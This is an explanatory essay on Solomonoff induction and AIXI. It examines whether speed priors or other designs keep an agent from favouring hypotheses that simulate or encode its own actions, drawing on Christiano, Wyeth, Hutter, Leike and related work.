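# Speed priors and hypotheses that encode an agent's own future actions

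## Background: agents that learn by weighing programs

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction in which the hypotheses are computer programs. The predictor starts with every possible program, gives short programs more weight than long ones, discards each program whose output disagrees with the observations, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, is still the usual starting point for mathematical work on general-purpose agents.

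An agent's actions affect what it observes, which creates a problem that a pure predictor doesn't have. Some programs reproduce the agent's observations perfectly by computing what the agent will do. Such a program can correctly predict everything that happens but give wrong predictions for what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which the agent needs to know when choosing an action. A speed prior, which also gives less weight to slow programs, looks like a natural fix because running a copy of the agent takes time.

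### Programs as hypotheses

Fix a programming language, or in the theory's terms a universal machine U that can run any program. A program is a string of bits, and its output is another string of bits, possibly endless. Read as a hypothesis, the program amounts to the claim that the agent will observe exactly that output. A program p of length |p| has the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The figure is the chance of hitting on p by tossing a coin for every bit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, accordingly define the Solomonoff prior of a string x as the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input consists of random bits:

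$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The probability that the next bit is b, after the string x, is then M(xb)/M(x).

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) describes how the predictor learns by removing every program that failed to print the latest observation and predicting from the weight that remains. This is the simplest form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. A program that prints a definite sequence gave the observation a probability of one or zero, so before rescaling its weight either stays the same or becomes zero.

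Two programs that have both predicted every bit correctly therefore keep the ratio of their starting weights, however many bits have been observed. Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0101… forever, and a 25-bit program prints the same sequence for a thousand bits and then only zeros. The shorter program starts with 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one. That ratio holds until the 1,002nd bit, the first on which the two programs disagree.

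Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, in which case updating reduces their weights by degrees instead of ruling them out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives each such hypothesis ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν.

The scheme predicts very well. Leike and Hutter cite a bound on its errors when a computable source generates the data. If a predictor that knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E. Meulemans and colleagues also give a bound on the loss incurred while learning, which is proportional to the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight. With weights of 2^(−K), that logarithm is the length of the hypothesis in bits.

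This method is so general that no computer can carry it out. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs print x, but some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains that the inductor must not loop even when one of its hypotheses does, which requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program ever stops. An ordinary computer can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that print x. The running total approaches M(x) and never exceeds it, but there is no way to compute how far it still has to go. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable.

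A classic argument by contradiction shows that no algorithm can compute the predictions of the Solomonoff prior. Suppose some program computed them. A second program could run the first and always print whichever bit had the lower probability. Its output would be a computable sequence, so the Solomonoff prior would have to learn to predict it, yet the prediction would fail at every step.

### AIXI

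Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the situation in which AIXI operates. Agent and environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept, which consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r. The sequence of past actions and percepts is the history, and the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can. At step k, with a planning horizon that ends at step m, AIXI chooses its action by the following rule, in the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use in *Embedded Agency*:

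$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that print the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, where ℓ(q) is the length of q. Everything before step k has already happened, so a program that does not reproduce the history contributes nothing, and the formula therefore already includes Bayesian updating. The bracket in the middle is the total reward from step k to the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima describe the agent's planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum represents the agent picking the best action at that step.

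To compare actions, then, AIXI runs each surviving program on all of them, including those it will not take. The convergence theorem that Meulemans and colleagues quote covers only the histories that arise from the policy the agent follows, not the alternatives it leaves untried. A pure predictor's prior soon matters little because data outweigh it, but an agent's prior may continue to determine what the agent expects from an action it has never tried. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. This is some reason to think that using a speed prior, which changes only the prior, could matter a good deal.

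### Two ways to treat actions

In AIXI's formula, each program takes the agent's actions as input. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes AIXI as doing Solomonoff induction only on the percepts. Each program is therefore an action-as-input model, a hypothesis that predicts percepts but not the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter stress that such a model is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

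The alternative is a joint model, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and predicts all of it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe this as the most direct way to turn AIXI into an agent that treats itself as part of the world, and they call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

A very simple world, which Wyeth and Hutter use for another purpose, shows the difference. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and each press brings a reward equal to the number on the button. An action-as-input model of this world is the program "return the input", which stays tiny however complicated the agent's behaviour becomes, because it doesn't have to predict the presses. A joint model has to print the presses as well as the rewards. It could be "toss a coin, print the result, print it again" or "run the agent's algorithm,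 print the button it chooses, print it again". Both programs correctly make the reward match the press, but only the second predicts which button the agent will press, since the first picks one at random.

How the agent updates its weights decides what this is worth. Write h for the history so far, a for the new action and e for the percept that follows. For an action-as-input model ν and a joint model λ, the rules that Meulemans and colleagues give come down to

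$$w(\nu \mid h a e) \propto w(\nu \mid h)\;\nu(e \mid h a)$$

$$w(\lambda \mid h a e) \propto w(\lambda \mid h)\;\lambda(a \mid h)\;\lambda(e \mid h a)$$

The extra factor in the second line, λ(a | h), is the probability that the joint model assigned to the agent's own action. This factor makes the agent's choices count as evidence about the world. In the two-button world, each press halves the weight of the coin-tossing model relative to the model that runs the agent.

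Letting actions count as evidence is defensible. If an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its own move shows what the copy will do, and Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of cooperation on that fact. A problem arises when the agent considers an action that a joint model rules out. The model that runs the agent gives the other button probability zero, so its prediction for that button is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant treat this difficulty as basic to any agent that can know its own behaviour. Wyeth once thought that induction on the whole sequence solved the problem of putting AIXI inside its world, but came to regard it as a worse theory of intelligence, partly because it leaves unclear how the agent should plan.

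### Why AIXI never meets itself

No program can run AIXI, so AIXI is never among its own hypotheses. Those hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approach their probabilities from below. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI itself is not even limit computable, so no ordinary program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's action. This is partly because of ties. When two actions have equal value, either will do, but it may take forever to find out that they are equal. An agent that only has to come within some small margin ε of the best value avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that, with a suitable definition of value, it is limit computable. Even so, none of its hypotheses can predict its actions with certainty.

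Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic because the agent is made of a more powerful kind of stuff than the environments it reasons about. For the same reason, AIXI's hypothesis class excludes every environment that contains a second AIXI. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict actions, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that the process that generates those actions is still outside the hypothesis class, so their proofs treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

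AIXI's uncomputability rules out only the programs that would predict AIXI by simulating it, since no program can run its algorithm. A program can still contain AIXI's first thousand actions as a list of a thousand symbols. If AIXI settles into pressing one button forever, a program of a few bits predicts every press.

Any agent that people actually build will be computable, so this last protection won't apply to it. Wyeth and Hutter observe that when a lower semicomputable policy interacts with a lower semicomputable environment, the combined history has a lower semicomputable distribution. That distribution therefore belongs to the class of joint hypotheses. The standard trick of joining two programs gives a rough estimate of its weight (an illustration, not a published result). If the agent's code is A bits long and the environment's is B bits long, some program of about A + B bits generates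 actions and percepts together, and its weight is about 2^(−(A+B)). A can be small even when the agent learns a vast amount, because its code has to contain the search over programs but not the results. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it may penalize self-simulation only slightly.

A real agent runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, so an accurate enough description of that world includes the agent's own computation. Soares argues that this causes a problem for one well-known kind of approximation, an inductor that considers only programs shorter than l bits that use at most t steps per turn. The inductor has to run all of these programs, so it uses more than t steps per turn itself, and so does any program that simulates a world containing it. The inductor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. The time limit excludes self-simulating hypotheses,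 as some people want, but it also excludes the true description of the world.

### The question

An action-encoding hypothesis contains or computes the agent's actions itself, whether by simulating the agent, storing a list or following a rule. In the two-button world, for example, the program "return the input" has an action-encoding alternative, "ignore the input, run the agent's algorithm, and return the number of the button it chooses". The two programs print the same rewards as long as the agent runs that algorithm undisturbed. They differ only in the rewards they assign to presses that never happen. If the algorithm is about to choose 1, the first program gives a reward of 0 for pressing 0, while the second gives a reward of 1 for either button.

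Action-encoding hypotheses of this kind should lose weight relative to a rival that takes the agent's actions as input, predicts the same percepts for the actions actually taken, and predicts correctly for the other actions. A penalty that reduces both weights by the same factor doesn't help, because their ratio stays the same. This could easily happen if both hypotheses have to simulate the same large piece of physics.

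The evidence is the history that the agent produces by following its own algorithm. If the agent does something that an action-encoding hypothesis did not predict, and the percepts show it, ordinary updating lowers that hypothesis's weight and no special prior is necessary. The hard cases are the hypotheses that predict every action correctly. If the agent updates on percepts alone, the history does not change the ratio of the two weights, which under the Solomonoff prior stays at 2 to the power of the difference in program length. If the agent updates on its actions too, the history can favour the action-encoding hypothesis. The question is whether a penalty on running time can push the ratio towards zero as the history grows, or at least make it small enough that the agent makes the same choices as it would if the action-encoding hypothesis were absent.

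No published theorem seems to answer this question, and the relevant work is scattered. In algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the lengths of programs, Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the original speed prior, and the later paper *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* established how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute. Both papers are about predicting sequences, with no agent whose actions could be part of the sequence. Research on agents inside their worlds covers self-prediction but mostly sets running time aside. It often uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that let programs reason about programs of equal power.

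The rest of the discussion has taken place on research forums. Two posts, *Deception I ain't got time for that* and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, consider what a speed prior might exclude, but they focus on deceptive programs, which behave well during training in order to pursue other aims later. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, argues that neither AIXI nor its computable approximation has the right kind of self-model to take seriously the idea that it is a physical thing. Paul Christiano's post *AIXI and Existential Despair* is closest to the present question. It compares a model that uses the agent's output with one that recomputes that output from the laws of physics.

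## Hypotheses that ignore the agent's real output

In AIXI, every program receives the agent's actions as input but need not use them. Paul Christiano builds on this in his post *AIXI and Existential Despair* to argue that a physical agent designed along AIXI's lines would come to favour programs in which its output has no effect, and would then behave erratically.

### Christiano's boxed agent

An agent A runs an approximate version of AIXI on a computer inside an indestructible box. Percepts arrive through an input wire, W1, and actions leave through an output wire, W2. Christiano assumes that the universe around the box has simple laws and a simple starting state, which A can infer. A program that simulates this universe needs another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the two wires. Those bits encode instructions such as "read the voltage on W1 at these times" and "set the voltage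 on W2 at these times".

Christiano then asks what A would learn if it could carry out Solomonoff induction perfectly, and describes two candidates. Model 1 simulates the universe, including the box, but at every step it overwrites the voltage on W2 with the action it has received as input. It then predicts whatever arrives on the simulated W1. Model 2 runs the same simulation but does not overwrite W2. The simulated computer in the box computes A's action by the ordinary laws of physics, the signal travels down the simulated wire, and Model 2 never uses its input.

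The argument fails if A is literally a perfect inductor, because no program can run one and so Model 2 could not exist. For the argument to work, A must be an ordinary program with a very large stock of hypotheses. A commenter on the post objected that such an agent could rarely model itself either. Christiano answered that he can't model himself or other people exactly, but he can still learn a model in which human behaviour results from physical law. Whether a bounded agent could ever verify Model 2 depends on running time, which the Solomonoff prior ignores.

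### Why observation cannot separate the two models

Let u be the action that A's algorithm computes at some step, and let F(x) be the percept that physics delivers when W2 carries the signal x. For an input a, the two models predict

$$\text{Model 1: } e = F(a) \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } e = F(u)$$

A always outputs what its algorithm computes, so every step of the real history has a = u and both predictions are correct. The predictions differ only for an action that A considers but doesn't take. Model 2 contains the computer, the wire and anyone who might cut it, so it predicts the signal that W2 carries whether or not W2 is cut. This answers a commenter who argued that the models could not both be perfect predictors, since Model 1 would be right with W2 intact and Model 2 only with W2 cut.

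The ratio of the two weights therefore stays at its prior value, however many observations the agent makes. If Model 1 is 10,000 bits longer, Model 2 has 2^10,000 (about 10^3,010) times Model 1's weight. AIXI's convergence guarantees don't help, because they cover only predictions about the actions it takes, and an agent with nearly all its weight on Model 2 predicts the results of those actions perfectly.

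Christiano assumes the figure of 10,000 bits and uses it slightly inconsistently. He introduces it as the number of bits needed to specify both wires, then uses it for the difference between the models, although Model 2 has to find W1 too. When a commenter pointed this out, he agreed that a program that had already found W1 would need substantially fewer bits to find W2, but he thought the number would still be large enough for the argument to work.

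### Why Model 2 alone does no harm

AIXI scores an action by averaging the rewards that the surviving programs predict for it. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights of the two models and Q₁(a) for the total reward that Model 1 predicts after action a. The score is then

$$Q(a) = w_1\,Q_1(a) + w_2\,Q_2$$

Model 2 ignores its input, so Q₂ doesn't depend on a. It adds the same amount to every action's score and doesn't affect which action scores highest. In the world of two buttons, each press gives a reward equal to the number on the button. If Model 1 has a weight of only 0.001 and Model 2 predicts a reward of 1 for either button, button 0 scores 0.999 and button 1 scores 1. The agent presses 1, as it would without Model 2.

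The same is true of multi-step plans, since a policy's value in a mixture is a weighted sum of its values in the parts. Wyeth had this in mind when commenting under *AIXI and Existential Despair* that, as long as AIXI fully controls its actions, it would ignore the possibility that the environment is computing them, because that possibility should cancel out of the expected utility calculation. This is correct for Model 2.

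This is correct, at least for an agent that compares scores exactly. A computable approximation of AIXI, however, has to treat actions as tied when their scores lie within some margin ε. Model 2 multiplies every difference between the actions' scores by w₁, which is about 10^−3,010 with the 10,000-bit gap. Any margin that an engineer would think of choosing therefore makes all actions tie, and A follows its tie-breaking rule. This calculation is not in Christiano's post.

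One could restore the scale by excluding every program whose predictions don't depend on its input. A commenter suggested almost exactly this, arguing that only programs that respond to input matter, so the agent might as well consider no others. That would not be enough to make A behave sensibly. Christiano had pointed out earlier in the same exchange that some programs only slightly more complicated than Model 2 match it on everything observed but do respond to input. Those programs would remain after the exclusion.

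### A reward for an arbitrary string

Christiano's example of such a program is Model 3. Like Model 2, it simulates physics and ignores A's outputs, except that if A ever outputs the string 0011011000111010100, it adds a large reward to A's next percept. Christiano calls the example intentionally silly, but he uses it to illustrate that a great many programs lie between Model 2 and Model 1 in length, and that each can attach any consequence to an output A has not yet produced.

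The following arithmetic is also not Christiano's. Suppose the 19-bit string and the rule that detects it take 200 bits in total. Model 3 is then 9,800 bits shorter than Model 1 and has about 10^2,950 times its weight. If no single step can give more than 1 unit of reward, Model 1's predictions could outweigh 1 extra unit predicted by Model 3 only if A planned about 10^2,950 steps ahead, so in practice Model 1 has no effect on A's choices.

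A would therefore output the string. Nothing special would happen, Model 3 would be ruled out, and A would turn to the next program of the same form with another string. Christiano means this only as an illustration of the kind of failure, since many other programs would be influencing the decision at the same time. A could not work through all the strings in any practical amount of time. A well-chosen sequence of 524,306 bits contains all 524,288 strings of 19 bits, but each added bit doubles the number of strings, and the strings can grow beyond 9,700 bits before the program that contains one becomes as long as Model 1. Outputting all the 100-bit strings would take about 40 trillion years at a billion bits per second.

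An agent can test a program's prediction of reward by acting on it. A program can instead predict a penalty, such as "from step one million onwards, any output other than 0 ends all reward forever". An agent that takes this seriously outputs 0, so it never tests whether the prediction is true.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a theorem based on a threat of this kind. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment ν that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives zero reward forever. They give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so the weight of ν never falls. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as π's expected future reward,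 on the same scale, stays above ε. Such an agent, choosing among slot machines, can get stuck forever on any machine that gives some reward.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. To get it, they had to choose a universal machine that gives the threat half of all the weight, and they regard such machines as unnatural. Christiano's argument doesn't need such a machine. If Model 1 really is 9,800 bits longer than a program that contains a threat, the gap has the same effect as a small ε, and A would obey any policy that it expected to earn more than about 10^−2,950 of the maximum reward. The theorem doesn't establish how long Model 1 is, so it doesn't confirm Christiano's conclusion, but it does show that the mechanism works and that more data doesn't necessarily undo it.

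### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

For every program that predicts a reward for outputting some string, there is another that predicts a punishment for it. A commenter under the post proposed a Model 3.1, which adds an amount to A's utility after a given output, and a Model 3.2, which subtracts the same amount. If the two are equally long, they have equal weight before and after any observation, and their effects on A's decision sum to zero. If all such programs cancel in pairs like this, Model 1 again determines A's decision.

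Christiano anticipated this in the post and compares the situation to Pascal's wager. There too, an unlimited supply of gods might reward or punish any act, and one can hope that the rewards and punishments balance. He grants that the strange models might cancel out, but calls this "outlandishly unlikely".

On an ordinary universal machine he is surely right, because with the figures above, the promises and threats attached to a string would have to match to about one part in 10^2,950 before Model 1 could determine the agent's choice. If the word for "subtract" is one bit longer than the word for "add" in the machine's language, Model 3.2 has half the weight of Model 3.1, and half the promised reward remains uncancelled. Many longer programs do the same job as each of these two and add small amounts to each side, but there is no reason for the totals to agree to nearly three thousand decimal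 places unless something in the machine forces them to.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) shows how a designer can force every environment to have exactly the same complexity as its dual, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. On most machines an environment and its dual need not be equally complex, but the paper constructs machines that make them so by requiring every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program as usual. NEG reverses the sign of the rewards in the history before the program reads them, then reverses the sign of the rewards in its predictions.

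But Model 3.2 is not the dual of Model 3.1, because it has to reverse only the bonus and keep the ordinary rewards as they are. The dual reverses all of the rewards, including the ordinary ones that A has been receiving through W1, so the first nonzero reward in the history refutes it. The symmetry that Alexander and Hutter achieved therefore doesn't guarantee that Models 3.1 and 3.2 are programs of the same length.

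A stronger symmetry, in which every prediction about an untried action has an opposite of equal weight, would go too far because it would also cancel Model 1's predictions about untried actions. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior behaves this way for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Their machine requires every program to start with an m-bit string that scrambles the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. For each program that rewards button 1 at some step, an equally long one rewards button 0. The percepts are therefore independent of the actions, and every policy is optimal.

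So cancellation helps only if it removes Model 3 and similar programs but keeps Model 1. A prior would have to separate the two kinds of program, and weighting them by length favours the kind that needs to be removed.

A tries a string when the promises for it outweigh the threats, and this refutes both. If the threats are stronger, A avoids the string and refutes neither, so over time we would expect the surviving superstitions to be mostly prohibitions.

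### How much longer Model 1 really is

Everything so far depends on Model 1 being far longer than its rivals, and Wyeth has a better objection on this point. In the same comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Wyeth pointed out that AIXI's complexity penalty treats actions differently from percepts. Hutter's design supplies the actions on a separate input, so they don't add to a program's length. On this view, Christiano's worry mainly concerns agents that apply Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together, and cases where something interferes with the agent's actions.

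The clearest example is the two-button world, which returns each action as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's mixture dominates this environment, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below some fixed positive number, for any sequence of actions. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. If the program "return the input" takes 20 bits, it contributes 2^−20 to AIXI's mixture at every length of history, whatever the agent does. If the shortest program that ignores its input and computes the presses itself takes 5,000 bits, its weight is smaller than the first program's by a factor of about 2^4,980.

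Years earlier, a commenter had made the same point using the example of a repeater station that sends A's output straight back to A. "It's a repeater" is a much shorter theory than one that ignores the output and reproduces it for complicated reasons. Christiano replied that a physical simulation of the universe already includes A, so a program that contains this simulation needs nothing extra to produce A's outputs on W2.

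Wyeth and Christiano each point to bits that a model doesn't need, and comparing program lengths shows when each saving matters. Let S be the number of bits a program needs to connect its input to the right place in its simulated world, and let G be the number it needs to generate A's actions itself. The rest of the program is common to both models, so the model that uses its input is shorter when S is less than G. In the echoing world, S is close to zero and G is thousands of bits. In Christiano's universe, G is zero because the model has to simulate the whole universe anyway, and S is the number of bits needed to specify the wire. Wyeth is right that Model 1 doesn't have to explain A's actions, but Christiano's argument counts only the bits Model 1 needs for the connection.

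Realistic agents probably fall between these cases. A robot's best available theory of its surroundings will probably be a local model of a room, a road or a market, rather than one that starts from the beginning of the universe. Such a model doesn't contain the robot's own program. To ignore the input, it would have to add that program and enough of the robot's memory to run it, which makes G large. Christiano expects the same problem to arise with local models, "for identical reasons", but the reason he gives for G being zero doesn't apply to them.

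It carries over better if A can observe its own hardware. Suppose A's percepts include a reading from a circuit that helps determine the signal on W2. Christiano notes that Model 1 then predicts the reading correctly only if it simulates the circuit, and a program that does this already has most of what it needs to work out the action. Each such reading therefore lowers G. An agent that can't observe its own hardware has more reason than one that can to use a model that depends on its real output.

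S may also be much smaller than Christiano supposed, even in his own universe. One commenter suggested that a program might find W2 by reasoning about how AIXI behaves. There seems to be a more direct way, which is not in the published discussion. A program could run the plain simulation for the first ten thousand steps, find the first place where the signals match the input actions throughout, and overwrite the signal there with the input from then on. The actions don't add to the program's length, so it can use them to locate the signal. It needs a search routine and a rule for reading signals, but not 10,000 bits of coordinates. A few hundred bits might be enough, though that figure is a guess.

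This doesn't refute Christiano. If the search routine takes 500 bits and Model 3 takes 200, Model 3 still has 2^300 times the weight, which is enough to control A's behaviour. But the dispute now depends on the difference in length between two short pieces of code rather than on a large assumed constant, and nobody has calculated that difference.

The shortcut also adds running time, because this version of Model 1 has to search a simulated universe for a matching signal, while Model 3 only checks its input for a string. Both run the full simulation, so a penalty on slow programs would hardly change their ratio, and any change would favour Model 3. A local model that takes the action as input and never simulates the box can be far faster than either.

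### When the chosen action fails to arrive

Even Model 1 is wrong about actions that damage A's own computer. It sets W2 to A's chosen output by fiat, so it predicts that W2 will keep matching that output after the computer in the box has been smashed. Christiano observes that an agent convinced of Model 1 would not care about its own hardware, and that adding some belief in Model 2 wouldn't change this, because Model 2 has no effect on the agent's choices. This is known as the anvil problem, after an agent that sees no harm in dropping an anvil on its own computer.

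Wyeth illustrates a milder form of the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Wyeth worked out a remedy with Hutter in an earlier post on AIXI's behaviour "off-policy" (after actions that AIXI would not have chosen). At every step, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen throughout its history and uses those choices, instead of the actions it actually took, as the input to its hypotheses. If its percepts also show what its body did, the agent can treat any mismatch between choice and action as a fact about the environment, such as that commands are garbled in that room, and learn to stay out. Wyeth now calls this design hardened AIXI, by analogy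 with the radiation hardening of electronics, and argued in the comment to Christiano that such an agent could be taught to avoid the anvil.

Hardening gives the agent evidence on which Models 1 and 2 disagree, because the robot's choice and the signal on W2 now sometimes differ. Model 1 wrongly predicts that the wire carries the robot's choice even in the irradiated room, while Model 2 simulates the radiation and correctly predicts the garbled signal. The agent needs Model 1 with an added rule for when commands fail, which makes that hypothesis even longer. The procedure can therefore teach an agent to protect its hardware, but it doesn't reduce the weight of an exact simulation of that hardware, or of a Model 3 built on such a simulation.

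## Hypotheses that predict actions and percepts together

Wyeth defended AIXI by pointing out that its programs receive the agent's actions as input and never have to predict them. This defence does not apply to an agent that learns with joint models, because a hypothesis that predicts the agent's actions badly loses weight, however accurately it describes the world.

### How an action changes the weights

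Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI as the agent that plans optimally with predictions from a Solomonoff mixture over whole histories. Write νᵢ(ha) for the probability that hypothesis i gives to the history h followed by the action a, and wᵢ for its prior weight. The mixture's prediction for the next percept e then follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(hae)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)} = \sum_i w_i(ha)\;\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

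The weights depend on the action. When an agent considers an action a, it predicts with the weights it would have after taking a, so it judges each candidate action by a different set of weights.

The calculation that showed Christiano's Model 2 to be harmless does not hold for joint AIXI. There, a hypothesis can predict the same reward for every action and still affect the choice, because it has more weight when the agent considers an action that is likely under that hypothesis.

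The toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use as an example, has this structure. A parasite attracts its hosts to cats and also makes them unwell. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it feels nice and can't cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. An agent that treats its own action as evidence leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news about its health. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Its rival, causal decision theory, treats the action as an intervention that reveals nothing about what was already the case. Everitt and colleagues write both as averages over a hidden fact s:

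$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid ha)\,P(e \mid s, ha) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(e \mid s, ha)$$

If s stands for which hypothesis is true, the evidential formula is joint AIXI's rule. The causal formula leaves out only the action under consideration. It still contains h, which includes all the agent's past actions, so a causal agent of this kind also learns about the world from them.

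Neither rule does better in every problem. The evidential agent forgoes a harmless pleasure with the kitten, while the causal agent does worse in Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it expected the agent to turn down a further thousand. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule for their theory partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

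A hypothesis that runs the agent's algorithm exactly is fairly harmless under the evidential rule. It gives zero probability to every action the algorithm doesn't choose, so when the agent considers such an action, the hypothesis has zero weight and doesn't affect the prediction. This follows from the formula for the weights, although Wyeth and Hutter don't mention it. The hypotheses to worry about are those that predict the agent almost perfectly, give a small probability to the untried action, and are wrong about its consequences.

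At least one hypothesis must give an action nonzero probability, or the agent's prediction of what follows that action is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty and point out that a single universe of pure random noise is enough to meet it. But the requirement guarantees only that a prediction exists. If the noise were the only hypothesis that allowed the action, the agent would expect random percepts after it.

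### What joint AIXI can and cannot learn

Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some infinite sequences of presses in the two-button world, joint AIXI's mixture does not converge to the simple rule that the reward matches the press. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct reward is below 1 by more than some fixed margin. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the whole sequence of rewards a probability of zero, which cannot happen with AIXI's own mixture.

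They took the core of the proof from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, in which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff induction can learn a simple pattern in one part of a sequence when the rest has no pattern. Their practical example was a stream of labeled character images. A fairly simple rule may map each image to its label even if no simple rule generates the images. In the two-button world, the presses correspond to the images and the rewards to the labels.

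The failure comes from programs that stop printing. Because some programs halt or loop forever, the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to less than one, and the remainder is in effect a prediction that the sequence ends. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string that makes this remainder very large. They fix a number n and track estimates of the prior, which rise as the computation runs. Whenever the estimate for either one-bit extension of the string exceeds 2^(−n), they append the opposite bit. Each step discards at least 2^(−n) of probability, so the procedure must stop, and by then each extension has probability at most 2^(−n). The string itself has much more probability, because a program that contains little besides n can print it. For large n, nearly all the weight on the string therefore belongs to programs that print nothing after it. Joining many of these strings together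 and writing every bit twice gives the sequence of presses and rewards where the failure occurs.

So the joint mixture repeatedly gives too much probability to the history ending, but it never converges on the wrong reward, because the probability of the correct reward always stays above some positive constant. Solomonoff proposed a normalised version of his prior, which divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum over all of them. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change the mixture learns every deterministic environment. As long as the history never ends, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 for any sequence of actions, even one that an adversary picks. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Lattimore and colleagues also left open how fast the predictions converge.

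Neither result describes the actions that joint AIXI would itself choose. The agent may never produce the sequences on which learning fails, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

The negative theorem matters less than it seems to for an agent that people could build. No program can generate the troublesome presses, so no computable agent in a computable world will make them. Since the history of such an agent has a computable distribution, Solomonoff's original convergence theorem applies, and a full joint mixture would learn to predict both the agent and its world. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that plan with a joint mixture. If the mixture gives positive weight to the true combination of agent and environment, its predictions of the agent's actions and percepts converge to the truth.

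But these guarantees, like AIXI's, don't cover untried actions. An agent that always goes left in a deterministic world can satisfy every condition, learn to predict itself perfectly, and still have no reliable expectation about what would happen if it went right. Getting better at predicting itself can even make that expectation worse.

### An action that the agent never tries

A small example shows how this happens. The example and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from the literature. At each step the agent goes left or right. Left pays 5 and right would pay 10. Two hypotheses matter:

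- H1, with prior weight 1/2: the agent tosses a fair coin, left pays 5 and right pays 10.
- H2, with prior weight 1/32: the agent goes left 99% of the time, left pays 5 and right pays 0.

Suppose the agent has gone left 20 times and received 5 each time. Both hypotheses predicted every payment, so the percepts leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. The actions do not, because H1 gave each left a probability of 1/2 and H2 gave it 0.99. If the agent now considers going right, the two weights are in proportion to

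$$H_1:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 2.4\times 10^{-7} \qquad\qquad H_2:\ \tfrac{1}{32}\cdot 0.99^{20}\cdot 0.01 \approx 2.6\times 10^{-4}$$

H1 has about 0.1% of the total, so going right looks worth about 0.01 and going left 5. The agent goes left again, which counts as more evidence for H2.

| Lefts so far | H1's share when the agent considers right | Expected payment for right |
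|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 5 | 96% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 46% | 4.6 |
| 15 | 2.8% | 0.28 |
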